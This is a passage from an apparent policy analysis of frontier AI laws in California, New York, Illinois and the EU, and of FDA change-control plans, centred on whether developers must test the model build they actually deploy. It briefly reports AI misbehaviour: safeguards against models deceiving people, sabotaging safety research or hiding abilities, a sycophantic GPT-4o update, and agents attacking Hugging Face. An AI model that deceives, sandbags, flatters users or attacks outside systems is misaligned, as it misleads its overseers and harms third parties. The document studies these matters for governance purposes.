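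A developer's choice of definition can make a large difference. For example, one company might count only further training that materially increases a model's dangerous capabilities, while another might count any change that materially increases catastrophic risk in use.

| Change | Capability-based definition | Risk-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much better at cyberattacks | New report | New report, unless safeguards offset the increase |
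| The same weights get a tool that makes cyberattacks easier | No new report | New report if the added risk is material |
| The company loosens a classifier for biological weapons | No new report | New report if the added risk is material |
| An update makes the model more sycophantic | No new report | Probably no new report |
| A host releases a compressed copy | No new report | No new report, as the host is not the developer |

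*Hypothetical definitions applied to typical changes.*

The risk-based definition would cover more of the deployed configuration but require more judgement. For example, a company could decide that loosening a classifier had added no material risk because other safeguards remained. Outsiders can also observe a new model name more easily than a change in risk. Combining the two definitions might work better than using either alone. New weights and new access levels would be automatic triggers, and a risk-based test would apply to everything else.

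SB 53 does not clearly settle whether a developer's own definition of a substantial modification is binding. On one reading, the legislature left the decision to developers and asked only that they explain it. On the other, the duty to report on a substantially modified model applies whatever the framework contains, and a court can find that a change was substantial even if the company's own test excludes it. The second reading seems stronger, because the reporting duty is in a separate subdivision and also applies to developers that need no framework. Still, a court would probably give some weight to a reasonable definition that a company had published and applied consistently.

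### How a promise to test becomes enforceable

A developer that commits in its framework to testing the deployed version of a model must do so, even though SB 53 does not itself require such tests. Suppose Anthropic's framework said that before each release it would run its biology evaluations on the version offered to the public, with that version's system prompt, tools and classifiers. If Anthropic then released a version after testing only an earlier snapshot, California's Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty.

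The ban on false statements could apply to the same facts. If Anthropic wrote in its system card that it had tested the released version when it had tested only the snapshot, it might have made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or misrepresented its compliance with the framework, or both. A company can defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. That defence does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so an honest mistake about which checkpoint was tested could excuse the statement but not the missing test.

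The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. SB 53 does not specify whether a company that serves an untested build for a month commits one violation or several. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so neither users of the build nor rival companies can enforce the promise. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that publishes a misleading report breaks the law but does not face it.

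When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it accepted that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". It therefore matters which document contains a commitment. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go beyond the law. OpenAI has made a similar division. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it described its Preparedness Framework as including practices beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

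A promise to test the model as deployed would therefore be most clearly enforceable in the compliance document. If Anthropic made the promise only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could argue that breaking it did not violate SB 53's duty to follow the framework. The Attorney General might still rely on the ban on false statements if Anthropic broke the promise but claimed to have kept it. Keeping the two documents separate lets companies try ambitious methods without risking a penalty for each failure, but it also lets them leave their most demanding commitments out of the enforceable document.

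Developers can also change the framework, which they must review at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, so a company could drop a promise to test every public build and leave the old text up for as long as 30 days. Having to justify changes publicly may discourage companies from abruptly weakening their frameworks, especially just before a release, but a company that expects to change its methods has an incentive to promise less from the start.

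### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

An early dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking commitments that SB 53 had made binding, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The complaint concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI did not publish its separate compliance document until May. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity risk. For models at that level, the framework called for special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

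OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Its proxy evaluations had shown no long-range autonomy, and internal experts agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

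Critics disputed both the interpretation and the evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

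The critics have the better argument on timing. Outsiders can't use the framework to predict what a company will do if the company can first explain a condition in the same document that announces a release. The case on autonomy is less certain. A high benchmark score is evidence that a model can work independently, but neither the score nor OpenAI's proxies establish whether the model has reached the level OpenAI had in mind.

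Nobody in the dispute alleged that OpenAI had tested a different model from the one it released. But OpenAI relied on an evaluation result to decide whether it needed more safeguards. If a framework requires safeguards only for an autonomous model, testing the model with weak tools can lead the developer to conclude that the requirement doesn't apply. This would be less likely if the developer committed to measuring autonomy with the tools that customers will have.

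The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Without a public resolution, the episode set no precedent for interpreting an unclear framework. It did show that a case could begin with an outside group comparing a company's public commitment with its public safety report. A complaint that a company had tested the wrong build would be harder to put together, because the relevant facts are usually internal to the company.

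### How SB 1047 and earlier drafts differed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed stronger duties in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

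SB 1047 would have come closer to requiring a test of the deployed model. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that could help with a biological weapon unless the developer had reason to believe that its safeguards made the release acceptable. The natural evidence would have been an evaluation with those safeguards switched on. The ban would also have covered later use, so removing a classifier after release could have put the model's legality in question. SB 53 has no such ban, so a developer may release a dangerous model without breaking that law if it follows its own framework and describes the risk honestly.

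Drafts of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 stood between the two.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 drafts, summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Required before release | Developers describe their testing procedures | Developers describe how they approach assessment |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Annual | Annual from 2030 | None |
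| Maximum penalty | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

*Compiled from the Assembly committee's two analyses and the Future of Privacy Forum.*

The audits would have checked whether a company followed its own protocol, so they might have found that it had promised to test one version and tested another. By September, the legislature had removed the audits to address opposition to the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature also removed requirements to disclose testing, leaving a narrower law that satisfied some critics but not all. California returned to auditing in separate laws in 2026.

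Newsom had objected that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. There is a reasonable case for beginning with disclosure when nobody knows which evaluations work best. A statute that fixed a particular test harness in 2025 might have required companies to repeat an outdated test. That risk is a reason not to prescribe the method, but a law could still require a developer to identify the version it tested and explain how it differs from the one it serves.

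Anthropic, a large developer, has since supported a stronger duty. In June 2026, it recommended that frontier developers be required to test their models for defined catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency able to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). This would make testing compulsory but would not necessarily settle which build of a model they must test.

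### Who can clarify the law

The July draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

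Keeping the July provision would not have solved the problem of modified models, because it gave the Attorney General power over who was covered, not over what counted as a substantial modification. The department's list of definitions also omits that phrase. The legislature could define it, but for now its meaning will come from developers' frameworks and any court cases.

The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a developer or model is covered. The same standard would improve a definition of substantial modification. Outsiders can ask specifically about new weights or a new access level, so a rule based on those changes would be easier to check than one based on a company's private estimate of risk.

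*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as an exchange in which companies may design their own risk practices, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices that will shape the results for years. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

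Both recommendations would help with deployed builds. A detailed framework could contain a clear rule for retesting, and capable outside evaluators could examine whether the company's tests supported its conclusions. But although the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the Attorney General can sue, SB 53 gives neither an express power to order an evaluation or demand access to a running model. The "verify" part of the Carnegie formula will need support from other laws, company cooperation or evidence obtained in litigation.

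The report predicts that SB 53 will be an early step and says it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Federal legislation could change the legal position again, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

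## Later state laws: New York, Illinois and California's auditor laws

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's definitions and duties, including its threshold of 10^26 operations and its restriction to catastrophic risk. Neither state requires developers to test the version of the model that people use. However, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and California has passed two laws on who may audit or verify AI.

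### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the Act's entire text and moved its start date to 1 January 2027.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework on the same ten subjects as California's SB 53. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The stricter wording gives officials better grounds for rejecting a vague framework. But the RAISE Act doesn't make any particular test compulsory, so a company could describe in detail a process that never tests the public build.

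New York requires a new transparency report in the same circumstances as SB 53. Like SB 53, it also leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks when a model is "substantially modified", so a company can use one definition in both states.

New York's law differs more in the powers it gives officials. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, and it may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to make developers identify the snapshot, safeguards and tools behind each published result. It might also try to define "substantially modified", although developers could reply that the Act leaves the definition to their frameworks. The Act gives less support for a power to order tests, because the extra requirements it mentions all concern reporting or publication.

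Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, and renew it every two years or whenever the information in it materially changes. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If the office required a list of public builds, a developer could have to renew its statement when it releases a new build. However, the Act itself lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court might limit the office to information of that kind.

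New York's law is weaker than SB 53 in one respect, because it lacks specific protection for safety staff who report violations, though general employment law may cover some of these employees. An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company tested one build and deployed another.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits and some other duties begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

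| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required test of the deployed build | None | None | None |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
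| Protection for safety staff who report violations | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Express general power for officials to make rules | No | Yes | No |

*Compiled from the three statutes.*

Law firms describe the Illinois audit differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations", while DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks. The enacted text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports DLA Piper's reading.

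The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section and describe any material deviations. Besides the framework, the section covers the duties to publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out these duties. Nothing in the list requires the auditor to evaluate a model.

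The audit still concerns the model indirectly, because it checks whether the developer complied with its own framework. Suppose OpenAI promised to run its cybersecurity evaluations on every access level of Astra before release. The auditor would have to check whether OpenAI had done so for both standard access and Daybreak Blue, and whether its published summary matched the results. The auditor would not have to repeat the evaluations or decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. If OpenAI had promised only to evaluate "the model", the auditor might find full compliance even if OpenAI had tested only one of the two versions.

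An auditor who wanted to test a build could ask for access to it, since developers must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of their public documents. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records, but an auditor could argue that logs alone do not prove which weights or filters were running. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. The audit report must explain the methodology and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should be able to see whether the auditor examined a running system, unless the developer redacts that part.

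Illinois also requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could make results easier to compare across releases. But the law does not require a field for the tested snapshot or its safeguards, so a machine-readable summary may still omit what the developer tested.

### What a yearly audit can establish about a changing service

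A company may change its service many times between two audits. OpenAI updated chat-latest, its name for the newest ChatGPT model, three times between August and November 2026. An auditor who arrived the following January could not test the August version unless OpenAI had preserved it, but could examine how OpenAI had handled each update. The records might show who approved each change, which tests the company ran and why it did or did not publish a new transparency report.

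This lets an auditor see the changes a developer considered too small to disclose. By comparing the log of changes with the published reports, the auditor could check whether the developer had applied its own definition of a substantial modification consistently.

For a service that changes often, the auditor would probably have to take a sample. If a developer made N changes in a year, skipped a promised test for k of them, and the auditor examined n changes at random, the chance of finding at least one failure would be

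P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 changes, ten skipped tests and a sample of 20, the chance is about 66%. If the developer skipped only one test, it falls to 10%. An annual audit is therefore much better at finding a habit than a single lapse. Choosing the riskiest changes instead of a random sample would improve the odds, provided that the auditor could recognise them.

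The calculation also assumes that the log is complete. When someone altered Grok's system prompt in May 2025, the change bypassed xAI's review process, so a sample of reviewed changes would have missed it. An auditor might still have found that too many people could edit the prompt, which would be useful to know about xAI's controls but would not show which answers users had received.

Illinois does not specify how long a period each audit must cover or how soon the auditor must finish. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within four days, so even a prompt annual audit would usually have come too late to help the update's users. A clean report can support claims about how a company managed past changes, but not about the build running when someone reads it.

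### Who may verify or audit in California

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing those that fail to meet appropriate standards. Companies, academic institutions and non-profit organisations are among those that can apply.

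Under SB 813, IVO applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods for assessing AI systems, and the law sets no single standard for those systems. The agency considers existing standards when it decides what makes an applicant competent. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft's plan for an "advanced safety standard", with criteria for judging whether a system or model substantially exceeded minimum requirements and achieved demonstrable safety outcomes. The final law, as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such standard.

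Under California's auditor law, the agency setting the criteria for IVOs must consider an organisation's ability to assess risks "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, instead describes organisations that can test frontier models before release. The statutory phrase would fit an assessment of the live service better than a pre-release test. But it appears in a list of qualifications for IVOs, and no provision requires an IVO to examine the live service.

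SB 813 also doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. It gives them a different incentive, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. It could then matter in court which version was audited. A company might rely on an audit of its June build, and the injured person could reply that the September build, which had a new tool or a weaker filter, caused the harm.

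AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only people and firms registered with the same agency may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system or model to comply with state law. An earlier draft referred to audits that a state statute required of "an AI system or model". The change makes the law more clearly about auditing processes. A firm that only red-teams a model, without assessing the company's controls, apparently would not need to register.

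Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system or model, where such standards exist. They may not audit their own work, and anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area during the past 12 months may not take part in the audit. Accountants can instead meet several of the requirements by following their profession's rules.

Neither California law names the version that an auditor or IVO must examine. AB 1405 does require the auditor's report to state its scope and to disclose any material gaps in access and any matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess. If the scope included the safeguards on a public service and the auditor saw only test results from an earlier snapshot, the report would have to disclose the gap. The company could avoid this by agreeing on a narrower scope at the start. The report goes to the company,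 and there is no general duty to publish it.

SB 53 still does not require audits, so these laws prepare for a duty that California has not yet imposed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that more rules were likely to follow and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Auditing the process or the build

A process audit examines how a developer makes decisions, runs tests and keeps records, while an artifact audit examines the product itself, here a specific build. Illinois chose process audits, and there is a good argument for that choice. OpenAI serves Astra with several levels of access and can change any of them at short notice. No auditor could test every combination, but one rule for approving changes can apply to all of them, including future builds. A process auditor can also learn things that no model output would reveal, such as whether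 a safety team had the authority to stop a release.

A company can follow its process and still release a bad build. An auditor of the April 2025 GPT-4o update might have found that OpenAI had completed every required step, because its process did not include a test for sycophancy. This problem is worse in Illinois, where the developer writes the standard, so a company that promises less gives its auditor less to check. The Illinois auditor can recommend improvements where the company has deviated from the law, but need not criticise a weak framework that the company has followed.

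Testers who test the build itself don't have to rely on the company's description of it. A tester who sent images to GPT-6 Sol just after its release might have found its image-encoding fault, even if every document about the release was in order. Similar tests could reveal that a classifier was switched off, or that a safeguard worked in one product but failed in another.

Yet a tester who examined GPT-6 Sol on its first day would have measured a fault that OpenAI soon fixed, and the score would have been misleading by the end of the week. Artifact audits also make the tester depend on the developer for access, and often for computing resources. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the evaluation organisation METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate. According to the article on Senator McNerney's website, OpenAI provided the credits free, and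 METR used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. This does not show that METR's findings were wrong, but a test run by an outsider is not automatically independent.

Process audits and model tests complement each other, so the better design is to use the audit to choose the tests. An auditor could first find out which builds the company serves and which differences might affect risk, then test a few builds without letting the company select them. If a result did not match the company's records, the auditor would have reason to question both the build and the records. SB 315 appears to allow such an audit, but a company can comply by hiring an auditor who never tests the model.

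### How far states may go

States have been able to pass these laws partly because Congress has not agreed on a national one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous".

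The order does not cancel any state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to do that. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a conflicting law such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC disputes the commission's authority too. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still treated a court ruling on either effort as a possibility.

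Federal opposition can affect state AI laws without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a law based on notices before any court decided the cases. EPIC said the replacement removed important testing requirements. In Utah, a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

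A federal statute could have a much larger effect, since Congress can override state law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects include nearly everything that New York and Illinois require. The bill's effect on existing state laws would depend largely on whether "new" includes them.

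On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill, but not yet its full text. The revision would make the federal law a minimum standard and let more protective state laws survive, but someone would still have to decide which laws qualified. If Congress required audits of risk assessments while Illinois required audits of compliance and internal controls, each would cover something the other omitted. A state duty to test the deployed build would be easier to defend as more protective if the federal law required no such test.

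Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer could comply by following a designated federal rule, but only if that rule included equivalent incident reporting and independent audits of the company's risk assessments. New York's corresponding provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer following a designated federal rule would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports.

The elections of November 2026 make a broad ban on state laws less likely, because Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may still move faster than Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Fiefia objected that three years without new state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". Matt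 Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued for one national standard, saying that differing definitions and duties are especially costly for small businesses. That concern applies less to frontier laws whose main duties fall on companies with revenues above $500 million, though conflicting audit rules could still waste effort.

Developers could also challenge disclosure duties under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled companies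 to express opinions on controversial subjects.

A developer could argue that a catastrophic-risk report likewise forces it to take a position on a disputed question. California could reply that the report is about the company's own product and that the company chooses its own methods. Requiring a company to state which snapshot it tested and which classifiers were on should be easier to defend, because those are facts about a commercial service. A duty to run the test would raise the speech objection even less directly, because it governs what the company does before publishing anything.

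## Laws that assess the finished product: high-risk AI systems, medical software and cars

California, New York and Illinois let frontier developers decide which version of a model to test, but makers of many other products must show that the product they sell meets the rules, and often must show it again when the product changes. EU law applies this approach to high-risk AI systems, US law applies it to medical software, and both apply it to car emissions.

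### High-risk AI systems in the EU

The AI Act classes two groups of systems as high-risk, namely stand-alone systems for listed uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Under Article 111, the rules generally apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly.

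Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definition of this term: the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the legal requirements. These requirements cover subjects such as data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before release, against preset metrics and thresholds that suit its intended purpose.

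A company that builds a tool for screening job applications on GPT-6 Sol has to assess the whole tool, including its system prompt, its filters and the way it shows results to recruiters. A good score for GPT-6 Sol alone would not be enough. This comes closer to a duty to test the deployed configuration than anything in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which require providers to evaluate the model.

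Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. The recital is broader than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance. A provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the changed system, so the recital's wording is the safer guide, although only the definition is binding.

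Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. For example, the maker of the screening tool could state that the tool will adjust its rankings each week in response to recruiters' feedback, within fixed limits on its error rates. A provider that retrains its system by hand could apparently rely instead on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes every change planned in the initial assessment.

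*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider might write only that it will "update the underlying model from time to time", which would cover almost any change. An authority should reject that description, but the Act sets no minimum level of detail for it to cite.

Between assessments, Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system under a written plan, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. This data comes from the builds people use. If the screening tool began to reject many more older applicants after an update, monitoring could reveal it even if the provider had considered the update too small to assess. But the provider depends partly on its customers for the data, and Article 72 does not require it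 to rerun the original tests.

If the screening tool called OpenAI's hosted chat-latest model, OpenAI could change the tool's behaviour without the tool's maker doing anything. The definition of a substantial modification does not specify who must make the change, so the maker might end up selling a system that needed a new assessment. It could avoid this by using a dated snapshot, at least until OpenAI retired it. Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Advance notice of model updates would be an obvious term to include.

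The high-risk rules usually don't cover a general chatbot because high-risk status depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for writing, coding and many other tasks, and a recruiter who pastes job applications into it does not change the purpose OpenAI intended. Under Article 25, a business that repurposes a general-purpose system for a use the Act lists as high-risk can become the provider of a high-risk system. That business must then assess the whole system, while OpenAI keeps its duties for the model.

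The regime's rules on changes would suit hosted models quite well, because they depend on what a change does and not on whether the product has a new name. The reliance on intended purpose is harder to transfer. The maker of a screening tool knows which errors matter and can set a threshold for each, but the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't do this for every use. It could do it for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons, and the frontier laws already limit their scope in that way.

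### Planned changes to medical software

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker that regularly retrains its software could therefore face a new submission for each version. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and later changes that follow the plan do not need a new submission.

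The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 and kept the same three parts.

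The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker should also state how often it expects to release updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether all customers will get the same ones. Different versions may be in use at the same time, since a hospital may receive one adapted to its own patients.

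| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a thermographic camera, or giving results to patients |
| Feeding-tube software | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Looking for collapsed lungs in the same X-rays |
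| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

*Hypothetical examples from the FDA's 2024 guidance.*

In the ventilator example, the maker carries out a planned change without testing it as the protocol requires, so it needs a new submission even if the retrained software works well. If a maker departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized or its sale stopped.

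The intensive-care example also shows how a plan can prevent gradual decline. The maker must show that the retrained monitor detects unstable patients about as well as the original device, within a fixed margin. Let s₀ be the original's sensitivity, meaning the share of real cases it detects, sₖ the sensitivity after update k, and δ the margin. The maker has to show that

sₖ > s₀ − δ

for every update. If it could compare each version with the one before, every update might lose almost δ, and the total loss after k updates could approach kδ. With a margin of three points, five updates could cost nearly 15 points, although each had passed its test.

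Fibresolve is an authorised device with such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Some of the researchers worked for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve.

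The plan required version 2 to meet the statistical targets set for the original device. Its sensitivity had to exceed 30%, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared, had to exceed 80%. Version 2 also could not score more than ten percentage points below version 1 on either measure.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
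| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

*Results for all 300 patients, from Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues.*

Version 2 passed because the lower ends of both intervals were well above −10. Both intervals include zero, so the results do not establish that it was better than version 1. It passed even though it missed 46 of the 83 patients with the disease. The plan protected users against a much worse update, a more modest aim than showing that the device is accurate.

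The test also covered routing, because the overall results include 29 patients without a lung-capacity measurement, for whom the new product fell back on version 1. A test of the new model alone would not have reflected what about one patient in ten would receive. Reusing the same 300 patients makes the comparison fair, but it could weaken the test over many updates if developers learned which changes did well on that group.

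Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the plan as part of Fibresolve's original authorisation, which they date to 2024. The FDA lists a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", dated 7 November 2025, and the agency confirms in the clearance letter that it reviewed the plan then. It is therefore unclear from the public record which plan, if any, was in force before that date.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding them to EU medical device law. According to Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, manufacturers in Europe often sell a model that never changes, because an update can trigger a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues support the plans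 but point out that they cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate. This excludes much of what continuously learning systems do, as well as agents that search changing databases.

The same limit would apply to hosted AI models. A developer could plan for repeated changes, such as compressing the weights, adjusting a classifier's threshold or editing a system prompt, and state in advance which tests each must pass. A new round of training would be much harder to plan for, because the developer may not know what the model will be able to do afterward. The number of changes is also a problem, since the FDA wants a short list of changes for each device, while OpenAI may update chat-latest several times in a few months.

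The FDA's treatment of new abilities also depends on a narrow intended use. When the hypothetical intensive-care monitor is found to predict instability in advance, its maker needs a new submission because the maker wants to advertise that ability. No developer will advertise that its model can help with a biological weapon, so a rule for general-purpose models would have to depend on what the model can do, whatever the developer claims.

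The medical regime is less helpful for independent checks. Fibresolve runs in the cloud, so a hospital that uses it has no copy for an inspector to take. When Imvaria makes a change under its plan, it records it in its own quality system and does not have to send the FDA a new submission. To find out which version analysed a particular scan, an inspector would have to start with the company's records.

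### Volkswagen and the road test

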